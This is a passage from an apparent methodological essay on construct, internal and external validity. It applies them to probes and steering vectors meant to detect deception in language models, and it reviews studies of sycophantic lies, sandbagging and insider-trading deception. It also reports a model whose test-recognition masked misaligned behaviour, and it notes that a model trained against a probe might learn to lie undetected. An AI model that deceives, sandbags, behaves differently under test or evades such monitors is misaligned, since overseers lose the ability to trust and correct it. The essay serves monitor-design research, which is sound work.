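|---|---|
| Generic "honest person" and "deceptive person" instructions | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best of the specialised probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

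The generic probe's scores on individual datasets varied widely around its average. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model had to convince others of something false. It scored 0.374 on a dataset where models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, so it usually rated the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

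In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may be detecting a departure from what the role calls for, so an honest answer looks deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

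The 0.797 average is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The choice wasn't just luck, though. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and checked whether the probe for that kind did well on it. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe for 12. When they compared the probes' scores across all the data, the 16 kinds fell into only four groups. Evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies were nearly interchangeable.

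This is good evidence that a team should say what kind of deception it is worried about before it builds a monitor. It is also evidence that careful definitions are not enough. Natarajan and colleagues named every probe in advance, from a published classification, but half the probes weren't among the three best at detecting what they were named after. Only the experiments could show which distinctions the model seemed to make.

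### Causes that got their names later

Shadish and colleagues, in their reply to Gadenne and to Kruglanski and Kroy, agree with them on much, including that nobody can plan or describe an experiment without constructs. But they deny that researchers need the right constructs to establish that one thing caused another, so they call accurate labels useful but not necessary.

Part of their case is historical. Shadish and colleagues describe cases in which the causal relationship was real, but researchers took years to agree on what to call the cause or the effect. Researchers at the Hawthorne factory first attributed changes among the workers to the lighting, and later researchers attributed them to the obtrusive presence of observers. Psychologists have reinterpreted some effects of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, as effects of how people explain their own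 behaviour. Many findings in psychology and linguistics began with behaviourist names and later got cognitive ones.

They also point out that the two kinds of inference use different reasoning. A researcher shows that a treatment had an effect by checking that it came before the effect and ruling out other explanations, but names the treatment by comparing what happened with typical examples of the concept. Knowing that one thing reliably caused another is useful because it gives other researchers a reason to find out what the two things were.

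The Hawthorne example is less straightforward than they suggest. If the researchers claimed that their visit as a whole, including the new lamps, made a difference, they were right and only their name for the cause was wrong. The claim was false if it was about the lighting alone, and a second group of workers, observed under the old lamps, would have shown this. We therefore need to know which cause the researchers' claim named before we can tell whether the error was one of construct or internal validity.

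The example also shows that a wrong label can do harm before it is corrected. Researchers eventually corrected this one, but a factory owner who read the first reports might have spent a lot of money on lamps. A safety team choosing a monitor is in a similar position, since it may act on a wrong label before anyone corrects it.

Engineers have sometimes got results before they understood the causes. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) mention early aircraft designers, who adjusted wings by trial and error without a theory of lift. Biderman and colleagues tell the story as a warning, since flight became predictable only once a theory constrained the designs. But the designers could still tell that changing a wing had changed how the aircraft flew.

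The reply from Shadish and colleagues works better for neural networks than for factories. Kruglanski and Kroy were right that "the researchers' visit" is too vague to mean much without a theory of which parts of it matter. But *d* is a list of numbers that the team can publish, along with the layer and the strength, and anyone with the same model can repeat the intervention without agreeing on a name for it.

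The effect does need at least a rough definition before the causal test. A team can show that adding 8*d* changes the model's answers just by comparing the text. But to show that it increases lying, the team needs a grader, and to choose a grader it needs some idea of what a lie is.

### Deception, role-play or tone?

Suppose the team suspects that *d* represents either deception, playing a character, or a sarcastic tone. Steering can show that *d* changes the model's answers, but it provides little evidence about which of the three is responsible.

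| Test | *d* carries deception | *d* carries role-play | *d* carries tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add *d* while the model answers trivia questions | More false answers | More false answers | Perhaps more false answers |
| Have the model play a medieval peasant who sincerely believes false things | *d* stays low | *d* rises | *d* stays low |
| Ask for obvious sarcasm in the model's own voice | *d* stays low | *d* stays low | *d* rises |
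| Find cases where the model lies unprompted in a plain, businesslike voice | *d* is high | *d* is low | *d* is low |

Suppose the team starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. It thinks steering would produce more false answers with probability 0.9 if *d* carries deception or role-play, and 0.6 if it carries tone. When the false answers appear, the probability of deception rises only from 33% to 37.5%. The team then finds that *d* is high during unprompted lies in a plain voice, which it thought had a probability of 0.8 if *d* carries deception and 0.1 otherwise. This raises the probability of deception to about 83%. Without the steering experiment, the same observation would have raised it to 80%.

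*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports tests of this kind on existing deception probes. The researchers asked models for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", had them speak as aliens or medieval peasants, and had them recite or translate a deceptive line that someone else had supplied. The probes often flagged these responses, although none involved an intention to deceive. Such failures are a good reason to doubt a probe's "deception" label. They don't show that the probe detects only role-play or tone, because a direction can carry a mixture of deception, role-play and tone.

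Researchers can still learn something useful while features' labels are in doubt. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that seemed to be involved in deception. Two of them were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information". Steering against this pair scored 100% for its effect on deceptive behaviour, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 pairs made from the other eight features. Steering towards it scored 17.3%, compared with 3.7%. This is good evidence that the two features are unusually influential, and finding better labels for them wouldn't change that. But as Lin and Liu point out, steering a feature shows that it is causally relevant, not that it represents one indivisible thing.

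Checking a name properly usually takes several kinds of evidence. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) sets out four for a direction that seemed to represent valence, meaning how good or bad an outcome is. Applied to *d*, they would be:

- **Convergent:** *d* rises for the same lie whether the model tells it in an email, a chat or a table.
- **Discriminant:** *d* doesn't respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as sarcasm or the topic.
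- **Nomological:** *d* behaves as a theory of deception predicts, for example by rising before the lie appears and when the model has more to gain from lying.
- **Causal:** the model's own behaviour depends on *d*, beyond the fact that researchers can steer with it.

The last item makes it hard to finish establishing construct validity before starting on internal validity. If part of the evidence for calling *d* "deception" is that the model uses it to deceive, the team needs a causal experiment to justify the name. The convergent test also requires trying *d* in more than one setting, which overlaps with external validity.

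Even an accurate name may leave out what a safety team most wants to know. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that an experiment can identify a mechanism of deception without showing where the goal behind the deception came from. If a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, the lie doesn't reveal a goal of the model's own. "*d* carries deception" could therefore be true while "*d* carries this model's plan to deceive us" is false, and the team would need different evidence for each claim.

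### Provisional and validated names

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the definition a team starts with from the name its results justify at the end. A provisional definition only has to be clear enough to give predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, the team might call a response deceptive if the model states something it treats as false elsewhere, in order to make the user believe it. The team would then predict that *d* is higher for such responses than for honest mistakes, recited lines or open role-play, and decide in advance how many false alarms would make it drop the name.

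Writing the definition first takes little effort, and the argument for doing so is convincing. The team can still explore beforehand, notice that *d* seems to be about deception, and then write the definition before collecting new data. But it can't count the data that suggested the name as evidence for the name.

A validated name is different, because experiments often change what researchers think they were studying. Shadish and colleagues describe a 1968 study by Feldman of whether people cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. Two of Feldman's five measures of cooperation gave quite different results from the other three, so Feldman had to split cooperation into doing small favours and giving up money. *The Campbellian construct validity* (2024) adds that the different results could show only that there were two constructs, and that identifying them took further information.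 If Feldman had waited for a validated concept of cooperation before running the study, there would have been no results to reveal the split.

The construct-first rule is right if it requires only a provisional definition at the start. Kruglanski and Kroy's version requires too much, because a team usually can't validate a name before running causal experiments. But even given Shadish and colleagues' reply, a team still needs to start with some definition, at least if it wants its results to support a claim about deception.

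*The Campbellian construct validity* also notes that when a study turns out to have represented something other than what the researchers planned, they can rename it accurately, but the new name may refer to something nobody needed to know about. Suppose the tests show that *d* carries role-play. "*d* is the role-play direction" might be valid, but it would be little use to a team that wants to catch lies. The paper argues that researchers should choose constructs to suit the needs of their field, and suggests repeating the study properly as one option. For the safety team, that means keeping the definition of deception, no longer calling *d* the deception direction, and looking for a direction that fits the definition better.

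## The case for external validity first

A team can check whether *d* is high when the model lies in real conversations without knowing what *d* represents or whether it causes anything. On the external-first view, the team should start with that check because the monitor has to work in real conversations. Some philosophers and psychologists make the stronger argument that researchers often can't understand what happened in an experiment until they know something about the world outside it.

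### What an experiment can miss

Persson and Wallin (2012) support the stronger argument with research on overconfidence. Psychologists ask people a question, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and then ask how sure they are, on a scale from 50% to 100%. People who are 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time count as overconfident. Gigerenzer and colleagues, and later Juslin, argued that the experimenters had chosen unusually hard questions. Someone who knows little about the two cities falls back on how well they usually do at geography, which is a poor guide to hard questions. When researchers sampled questions at random from a representative range, the overconfidence disappeared.

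Other critics blamed the scale. Someone guessing is right half the time but can't report less than 50%, so any error in reporting looks like overconfidence. If they say 50% for half the questions and 60% for the rest, their average confidence is 55% and their accuracy is 50%, even if they don't generally overrate themselves.

By the 2002 definitions, the original experiments had internal validity, because the questions produced those answers. The mistake was to conclude that people generally overrate their own judgement. Researchers found the mistake by comparing the experimenters' questions with ordinary ones, and repeating the original experiment more carefully would not have revealed it.

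A team steering with *d* could go wrong in the same way. If all its trivia questions are obscure, the model may be close to guessing on many of them, and almost any disturbance could turn a right answer into a wrong one. A crude grader would count these errors as lies. Steering might have no effect on the model's answers to questions from real conversations, many of which it can answer easily.

Persson and Wallin also argue from the meaning of "cause". On views like those of Hume and Mill, a causal claim about one case has implications for other cases, so finding that A doesn't cause B elsewhere can refute the claim that A caused B here. Some defenders of randomised trials use a weaker notion, under which a treatment caused recovery if recovery was more common in the treated group and randomisation had removed other explanations. An experiment can establish this kind of cause by itself, but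 Persson and Wallin agree with Cronbach that the result has little scientific value.

This argument connects the two types of validity without putting external validity first. If the local claim implies the general one, establishing the local claim also establishes the general one, so a researcher could start with either. A failure in another setting is also rarely decisive, because a background condition may be missing there. For example, a match that won't light under water doesn't refute the claim that striking a match causes a flame.

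Their remaining argument concerns measurement. Psychologists who study perception show people a series of stimuli and ask how different they seem. E. C. Poulton described how the answers depend on the range of the series, so that the same difference can seem larger in one series than in another. An experimenter who uses only one range measures a mixture of perception and adjustment to that range. To separate the two, the experimenter has to know what range people expected when they arrived.

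Persson and Wallin conclude that internal validity requires external validity here, but they also say that the misleading measurement has perfect internal validity, since the stimuli did cause the responses. Both statements can be true only if "internal validity" means Guala's full understanding of the mechanism in the first and Campbell's narrow causal claim in the second. The narrow claim still holds, as it did in the overconfidence example.

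Range effects occur because one person goes through several conditions, whereas a model starts each run afresh. Within a conversation, though, earlier messages stay in the model's input and can change how it handles later ones.

### Representative design

In an ordinary controlled experiment, a psychologist varies one or two things and holds the rest fixed. Egon Brunswik (1956) thought that an experiment should instead include all the variables of a person's natural surroundings at their normal frequencies, which he called representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe two ways to do this: sampling stimuli at random from the environment, or constructing stimuli that preserve its properties.

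Brunswik's reason was that people adapt to their environment. If things that look small in someone's daily life usually are small, judging real size partly by apparent size is a sensible habit. An experimenter who shows equal numbers of large and small objects at each apparent size removes the relationship that makes the habit work, and may conclude that people are bad at judging size.

In a 1944 study, Brunswik measured how well the size of an object's image on the retina predicts the object's real size. Researchers followed participants for several weeks, stopping them at random moments to record the real size of whatever they were looking at, its distance, and the size of its retinal image. Retinal size had some power to predict real size, whatever the distance.

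As Persson and Wallin point out, this method shows how informative retinal size is, but it takes a controlled experiment to show whether people use it. Brunswik also needed some idea of how perception works to know that retinal size was worth measuring. Likewise, a team that samples real conversations can learn how well *d* predicts lies, but not whether the model uses *d* to produce them.

Persson and Wallin say that for mechanisms that adapt, external validity, or at least some aspects of it, appears to come before internal validity. They reason that an experiment on unnatural stimuli may never activate the mechanism it is meant to study, and that measuring the right thing matters more than measuring something else well. By the 2002 definitions, "measuring the right thing" is construct validity, but either way the practical advice is to use natural inputs.

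### Does a trained network adapt?

Further training can rearrange what a network has learned. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They compared language models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes' AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A deployed model's weights, however, usually stay fixed until the next round of training.

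A model with fixed weights can still adapt to the conversation it is in. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions along with each possible answer, and trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. They measured how well the separation held up with a margin:

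margin = sum over questions of (probe score for true answer − probe score for false answer)

A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe scores false answers as truer than true ones. This happened when the researchers told the model it was opposite day and showed it examples of reversed answers. The probe might have been tracking the expected answer instead of the true one, so they trained a new probe using opposite-day examples as well.

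The new probe failed in other conversations. In one, which the researchers replayed as if Gemma had taken part, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Afterwards, the margin was still positive for general science questions but negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but was still 95% on general facts.

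When Lampinen and colleagues had the model read an argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had much less effect. The researchers think the model's activations reflect whatever role it is playing. In some conversations, steering had opposite effects at different points. They tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after the answer had appeared, they couldn't show that the direction they probed had caused the answer.

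So a language model adapts in roughly the sense that concerned Brunswik. A team that tests *d* only on isolated trivia questions may therefore measure a relationship that reverses a few messages into a conversation. But a model is much easier to study than Brunswik's participants, because the team can rerun a real conversation from any message with and without an edit. Brunswik's argument is a good reason to take test inputs from deployment, but it isn't a good reason to postpone the causal test.

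Medical researchers often have to choose between internal and external validity. *Buying external validity at the expense of internal validity* argues that for many clinical purposes they should accept a less precise causal conclusion that fits ordinary practice better. For example, a trial might measure the effect of prescribing a drug, which depends on both the drug itself and whether patients take it. The trial can't separate the two, but prescribing is what doctors do. A safety team could likewise test a whole monitor, including its threshold and the people who review its alarms, and learn that it works without learning which part is responsible.

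### Proxy tasks

Some interpretability researchers already put something like external validity first. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start each project from a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. Since they can't study future models yet, they choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models and that should track the goal. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make them believe they had got closer to the goal.

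Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. It showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised tests, but they did need the vector to reduce its awareness of the test, not merely disrupt the model in a way that made it misbehave. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty, so even their pragmatic example depends partly on internal validity.

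They also describe how the lack of a proxy task slowed their work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. They learned little from better scores about what the features were good for. They learned more when they tested a prediction that probes built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

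Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that only catches written admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

A benchmark can have the same problem as replications that share a confounder. If every lie in the benchmark comes with an admission, a general lie detector and an admission detector will both pass, so the team has to add lies without admissions to tell the two detectors apart.

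This requirement is hard to reject, and Nanda and colleagues come close to stating it. Anyone who knew that both detectors would pass a test shouldn't count passing it as progress. The remaining disagreement is about method. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say which internal explanations their evidence leaves open, and which assumptions would narrow them down. Nanda and colleagues rely more on looking for flaws in their own proxies and testing on different data. The two groups also interpret the disappointing autoencoder probes differently. Nanda and colleagues see a problem that a proxy task exposed, while Joshi and colleagues see a predictable failure, because the training data never determined which features should carry over.

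A team can sometimes avoid the problem by sampling from the target setting. If the monitor catches 900 of a random sample of 1,000 lies from that setting, its catch rate there is about 90%, give or take two percentage points, whatever the monitor is responding to. The reply from Joshi and colleagues matters when the target is a future model or a setting that nobody has sampled, and those are the targets Nanda and colleagues care about most.

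### Do deception probes carry over?

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Yoo and Skapars then tried to improve the probes using only the role-playing data. They found the 100 directions, or principal components, along which the training activations varied most. A language model compared the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the best rating in two separate runs and trained a new probe on those alone. For comparison, they used labelled examples from each test dataset to find the components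 that worked best, but a team wouldn't have such examples for a new setting.

| Test dataset | Ordinary probe (AUC) | Probe on 19 chosen components | Probe on best components | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the other insider-trading dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Probes trained directly on each test dataset scored at least 0.869, so the activations contained enough information. But the components the ordinary probe relied on most transferred poorly.

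This is encouraging for insider trading but much less so for sandbagging, where the improved probe still ranks about a third of deceptive and honest pairs in the wrong order. The improvement came from judging what each component represented, so this isn't purely an external-first result. Yoo and Skapars say they did no causal validation, such as ablating the chosen components, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses them to deceive.

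Ying and colleagues found a sharper divide in a larger Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth, such as scientific facts or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a dataset where the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. That label can reasonably be disputed, so the low score there may be partly a construct problem.

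A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. A direction that works broadly can therefore exist even when probes trained on a single dataset fail to find it. Ying and colleagues could also explain which probes would carry over, using a measure of similarity between two probe directions *a* and *b*:

similarity = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the measure gives more weight to directions along which they vary more. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Its use for forecasting is limited, because a team has to train a probe on labelled examples from the new setting to get *b*, and it could simply test the old probe on those examples.

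A direction that carries over well can still steer a model poorly. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model with the broad direction and with directions specific to one type of truth, and measured the odds it gave to a right answer over a wrong one. On average, the specific directions raised the odds by about 5% and the broad direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which may have favoured the specific directions. Still, the result counts against the assumption that the direction with the strongest causal effect will also make the best monitor.

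*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found a similar split in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on unprompted deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception, while the best probes trained on instructed deception were 89% accurate on unprompted deception. But the directions from instructed deception generally steered the model more strongly. On prompts that gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to, one of these directions raised a judge's score for fabrication from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from unprompted deception raised it to 46. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for unprompted deception was only 53% accurate, so a team that chose *d* by its steering effect could end up with a poor detector.

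Evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle when inputs become longer or involve several turns of conversation. *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Some of the tested models have hidden habits, such as underperforming on maths. In at least one test, each model had a probe trained on its own activations, so success there doesn't show that a probe would work on a different model.

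### When can a causal effect carry over?

All these studies tried a probe or a direction in a new setting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) ask when researchers can calculate the result of such a test beforehand. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can work it out for a new population from experiments on the old one, observations of the new one, and explicit assumptions about how the two differ. In their first example, a treatment has different effects at different ages, and New Yorkers are older on average than the people in a Los Angeles trial. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, researchers can estimate the effect in New York by reweighting the Los Angeles results to match the ages of New Yorkers.

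The team with *d* could do the same with conversation length. Suppose steering raises the rate of lying by 30 percentage points in short conversations and by 10 in long ones. In the laboratory, 80% of conversations are short, but in deployment only 20% are. If *z* stands for conversation length, the formula is

effect in deployment = sum over *z* of (laboratory effect at *z* × share of *z* in deployment)

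The average effect in the laboratory is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. In deployment, it should be 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points.

This works only if steering has the same effect in both settings on conversations of the same length. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a selection diagram, which maps what causes what and has a marker pointing at each variable whose causes might work differently in the new setting. In this example, a marker would point at conversation length but not at lying. If markers pointed at every variable, the team could learn nothing about deployment from the experiment.

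Reweighting by the wrong variable can make the estimate worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that researchers record language skill instead of age. If New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the difference in skill is irrelevant and the researchers should keep the original result. If New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to reweight. They can't tell from data on skill which case they are in. Conversation length could mislead the team in the same way if role-play is what matters and long conversations are mostly role-play in the laboratory but mostly programming in deployment.

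Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Joshi and colleagues see the same habit behind model edits that work on one phrasing of a question but fail on another. They ask whether transportability could predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone makes it, a question that is still open.

Looking at deployment first is sensible, because a team that has never tested long conversations has no effect to put into the formula for them. But however much the team knows about the mix of conversations, it still needs causal evidence, from either the laboratory or the target setting, to estimate the effects.

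### Shortcuts that stop working

A monitor can do well in the target setting for a reason that won't last. *Rift* (2026) shows how easily success in new settings can mislead. Its deception probe was trained on one subject and got an AUC of 1 on others, such as geography and science. But the lies all followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The test couldn't have revealed this, because the format stayed the same when the subject changed.

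A representative sample may not reveal a shortcut, because it preserves the correlations that make the shortcut work. Suppose a company's instructions to a model mention sales targets in 98% of the conversations where the model lies, and rarely in the others. A monitor that relies on this correlation catches 95% of lies when the instructions mention sales targets and 20% when they don't, so it catches 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20% = 93.5% overall. If the company rewrites its instructions so that only 40% of lies come with sales targets, the rate falls to 50%. A random sample of 200 lies from before the change would contain only about four without sales targets, too few to give much warning.

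People can also break the relationship by acting on it. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss medical researchers who use cholesterol to predict heart disease because cholesterol is easier to measure. Once this substitute is accepted, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the old relationship may not hold for patients on the new drugs. Similarly, if a developer trained a model to keep *d* low, the model might learn to lie without raising *d*.

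Showing in the laboratory that *d* causes lying wouldn't remove the risk, since Lampinen and colleagues found that even the effect of steering can reverse during a conversation. A more direct check is to take real conversations in which the model lied, delete the mention of sales targets, and run them again. If the model still lies but the monitor's reading drops, the reading depended on the shortcut. This check combines natural inputs with a controlled change, but it works only for shortcuts the team has thought of.

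The objection matters more the longer the monitor has to work. A team that keeps sampling and labelling new lies can use a monitor that relies on a shortcut, and replace it when the catch rate falls. But if the monitor has to work on next year's model, the team has no lies from that model to sample, and this year's catch rate is a poor guide to next year's unless the team has some idea what the monitor is responding to.

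## The view that no validity type has priority

Putting construct or external validity first is difficult because each depends partly on the other types. A team can't fully justify the name "deception" without causal experiments, and it can't tell how long a monitor will keep working without some idea of what the monitor responds to. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, think any ranking is a mistake, because a general causal claim needs all three types of validity.

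Esterling and colleagues criticise the "Credibility Revolution", a movement in economics and political science that promotes randomised trials and similar designs. Its members call a causal conclusion credible only if it follows deductively from stated assumptions. Esterling and colleagues accept this standard but complain that the movement applies it only to internal validity, guessing what to call the cause and effect and how widely the result holds.

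### Four ways to be wrong

Esterling and colleagues write a general causal claim as "α causes β in γ", where α and β are types of event and γ is the set of conditions under which α causes β. They call the claim valid if it is true. It can be false in exactly four ways, one for each of its parts: α, β, γ and the causal relation.

Their example is an invented research group, the Gold Standard Lab, that wants more people to turn up for jury service in Riverside County, California. The lab randomly assigns half of the people summoned to get an ordinary reminder postcard and the other half to get a postcard warning of fines or prison. It finds that the warning increases turnout by 10% and publishes the claim "Enforcement messages cause juror turnout." It then repeats the experiment in Orange County, which is richer, and finds no effect.

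| Part of the claim | How the lab could be wrong | How a team steering with *d* could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| α | The warning worked because its text was longer | Role-play or tone produced the false answers, not deception |
| causes | People who already planned to come got more of the warnings | The steered questions were harder than the unsteered ones |
| β | The court counted excused absences as turnout | The grader counted honest mistakes as lies |
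| in γ | The warning works only in some communities | Steering works on trivia but not in business negotiations |

Good internal validity protects only against the second error. The first and third are failures of construct validity, and the fourth is a failure of external validity.

### What the postcard experiment establishes

The lab can't post a threat by itself. Its warning postcards also have longer sentences, more ink, a different tone and the number of a statute. Esterling and colleagues use Latin letters for what the researchers handled and measured, and Greek letters for what they want to draw conclusions about:

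treatment: *A* = α and θα

outcome: *B* = β or θβ

conditions: *C* = γ and θγ

Each θ stands for whatever accompanies the Greek letter after it. θα is the ink and the sentence length, which the lab assumes have no effect, and θγ is any feature of the setting that makes no difference, such as the type of card. The outcome includes an "or" because the court's record might reflect either a juror who turned up or one with a valid excuse.

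Randomisation lets the lab estimate the first of these quantities, but its published claim is about the second:

measured effect = average of *B* with *A* in *C* − average of *B* without *A* in *C*

claimed effect = average of β with α in γ − average of β without α in γ

*Three Faces of Validity* (Schwitzgebel, 2021) uses a study of coffee and sleep to explain the three substitutions needed to get from a specific result to a general claim. The researcher can replace *A* (a cup of dark roast) with α (caffeine) only if no other difference between the treatment and control cups affects sleep. Replacing *B* (readings from a motion sensor) with β (disturbed sleep) requires that the sensor isn't picking up harmless limb movements. To replace *C* (one student dormitory on one night) with γ (ordinary student life), the researcher has to know which background conditions the effect needs. A bigger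 sample wouldn't justify any of these steps. For example, it wouldn't separate the effect of caffeine from that of tannins, because everyone in the treatment group gets both.

Without such assumptions, researchers can make only the kind of claim that Cronbach called trivial, past-tense and local, and Esterling and colleagues say that nobody would publish such a claim.

They also redefine external validity as getting γ right, so a claim that holds in only a few places can have high external validity if it correctly identifies the conditions that matter. The lab could satisfy this definition by showing that the warning works except where people are affluent. The Orange County result isn't enough to show that, since the two counties differ in many other ways. A claim can also easily satisfy the definition without being useful to a safety team. "Adding *d* produces lies in trivia quizzes but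 not in negotiations" could be valid in every respect and still give the team no reason to install the monitor.

### What a steering vector carries

A steering vector can be a bundle in a quite literal sense. Suppose three directions at right angles, each of length 1, carry deception (*u*), role-play (*v*) and tone (*w*), and the team's direction is

*d* = 0.6*u* + 0.6*v* + 0.53*w*

Adding 8*d* then adds 4.8 units of deception, 4.8 of role-play and about 4.2 of tone. Rerunning prompts with and without the vector can't separate the effects of the three, because the vector always adds them in the same proportions.

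Real models show signs of this sort of mixture. Natarajan and colleagues noticed that their generic deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes steering a Llama model with a set of features related to deception and role-play. The model nearly always said it was conscious when the researchers suppressed these features, and mostly denied it when they amplified them. If the features represent deception, the result suggests that the denials are insincere. But if they represent obedience to the model's training, suppressing them may only have weakened a trained habit of denying consciousness. The researchers considered this second explanation, and argued that if it were right, steering should also have changed how willing the model was to produce forbidden content.

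The team has an advantage over the Gold Standard Lab, because it can subtract parts of a vector and doesn't have to print new postcards. Suppose it leaves tone out and adds the other two ingredients separately and together, with these results:

| Rate of lying | No role-play added | Role-play added |
|---|---|---|
| No deception added | 4% | 16% |
| Deception added | 18% | 30% |

Esterling and colleagues define a weak and a strong form of construct validity for the cause. The weak form requires that α makes a difference whether or not θα is present. Deception meets this requirement because it adds 14 percentage points in both columns. The strong form also requires that θα makes no difference, which fails here because role-play adds 12 points in both rows. So the team can say that deception causes lying, but not that it accounts for the whole 26-point effect of adding both.

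To do this, the team needs directions that represent deception and role-play, which is the problem it started with. Data in which the properties a direction might track conflict with each other can help somewhat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses such data to test probes. In one test, the model is told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience will score the wrong answer higher. In two similar tests, truth conflicts with the likelihood of the answer or with the beliefs of a character the model is playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, while a new probe passed them all.

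The same paper counts a false statement made in character as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its ordinary self, on the grounds that users see the same false content either way. A team that adopts this definition has a different β and shouldn't treat in-character falsehoods as grading errors.

The notation leaves out interactions between ingredients, as Esterling and colleagues acknowledge. If lying had reached 30% only with both ingredients and stayed at 4% in the other three cells, neither ingredient would meet even the weak definition, although the combination worked. Such interactions can occur in language models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three features in a small Qwen model that could be suppressed one at a time without harming the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all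 three at once often left grammatical sentences with the content missing. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

They also found that a label can depend on steering strength, so a name that fits 2*d* may not fit 8*d*. One feature was most active on text in which the model disclaimed being human, so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature moderately replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and amplifying it further eliminated disclaimers. Many of the Qwen answers were partly incoherent at that strength, but a Gemma model switched voices and stayed coherent.

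### Does joint necessity rule out an order?

Esterling and colleagues conclude that researchers need all three types of validity to deduce a general causal claim, and that "None stands separate and prior." They see no clear reason why anyone must know that some cause was at work before knowing what the cause was, or whether the setting had the conditions it needed.

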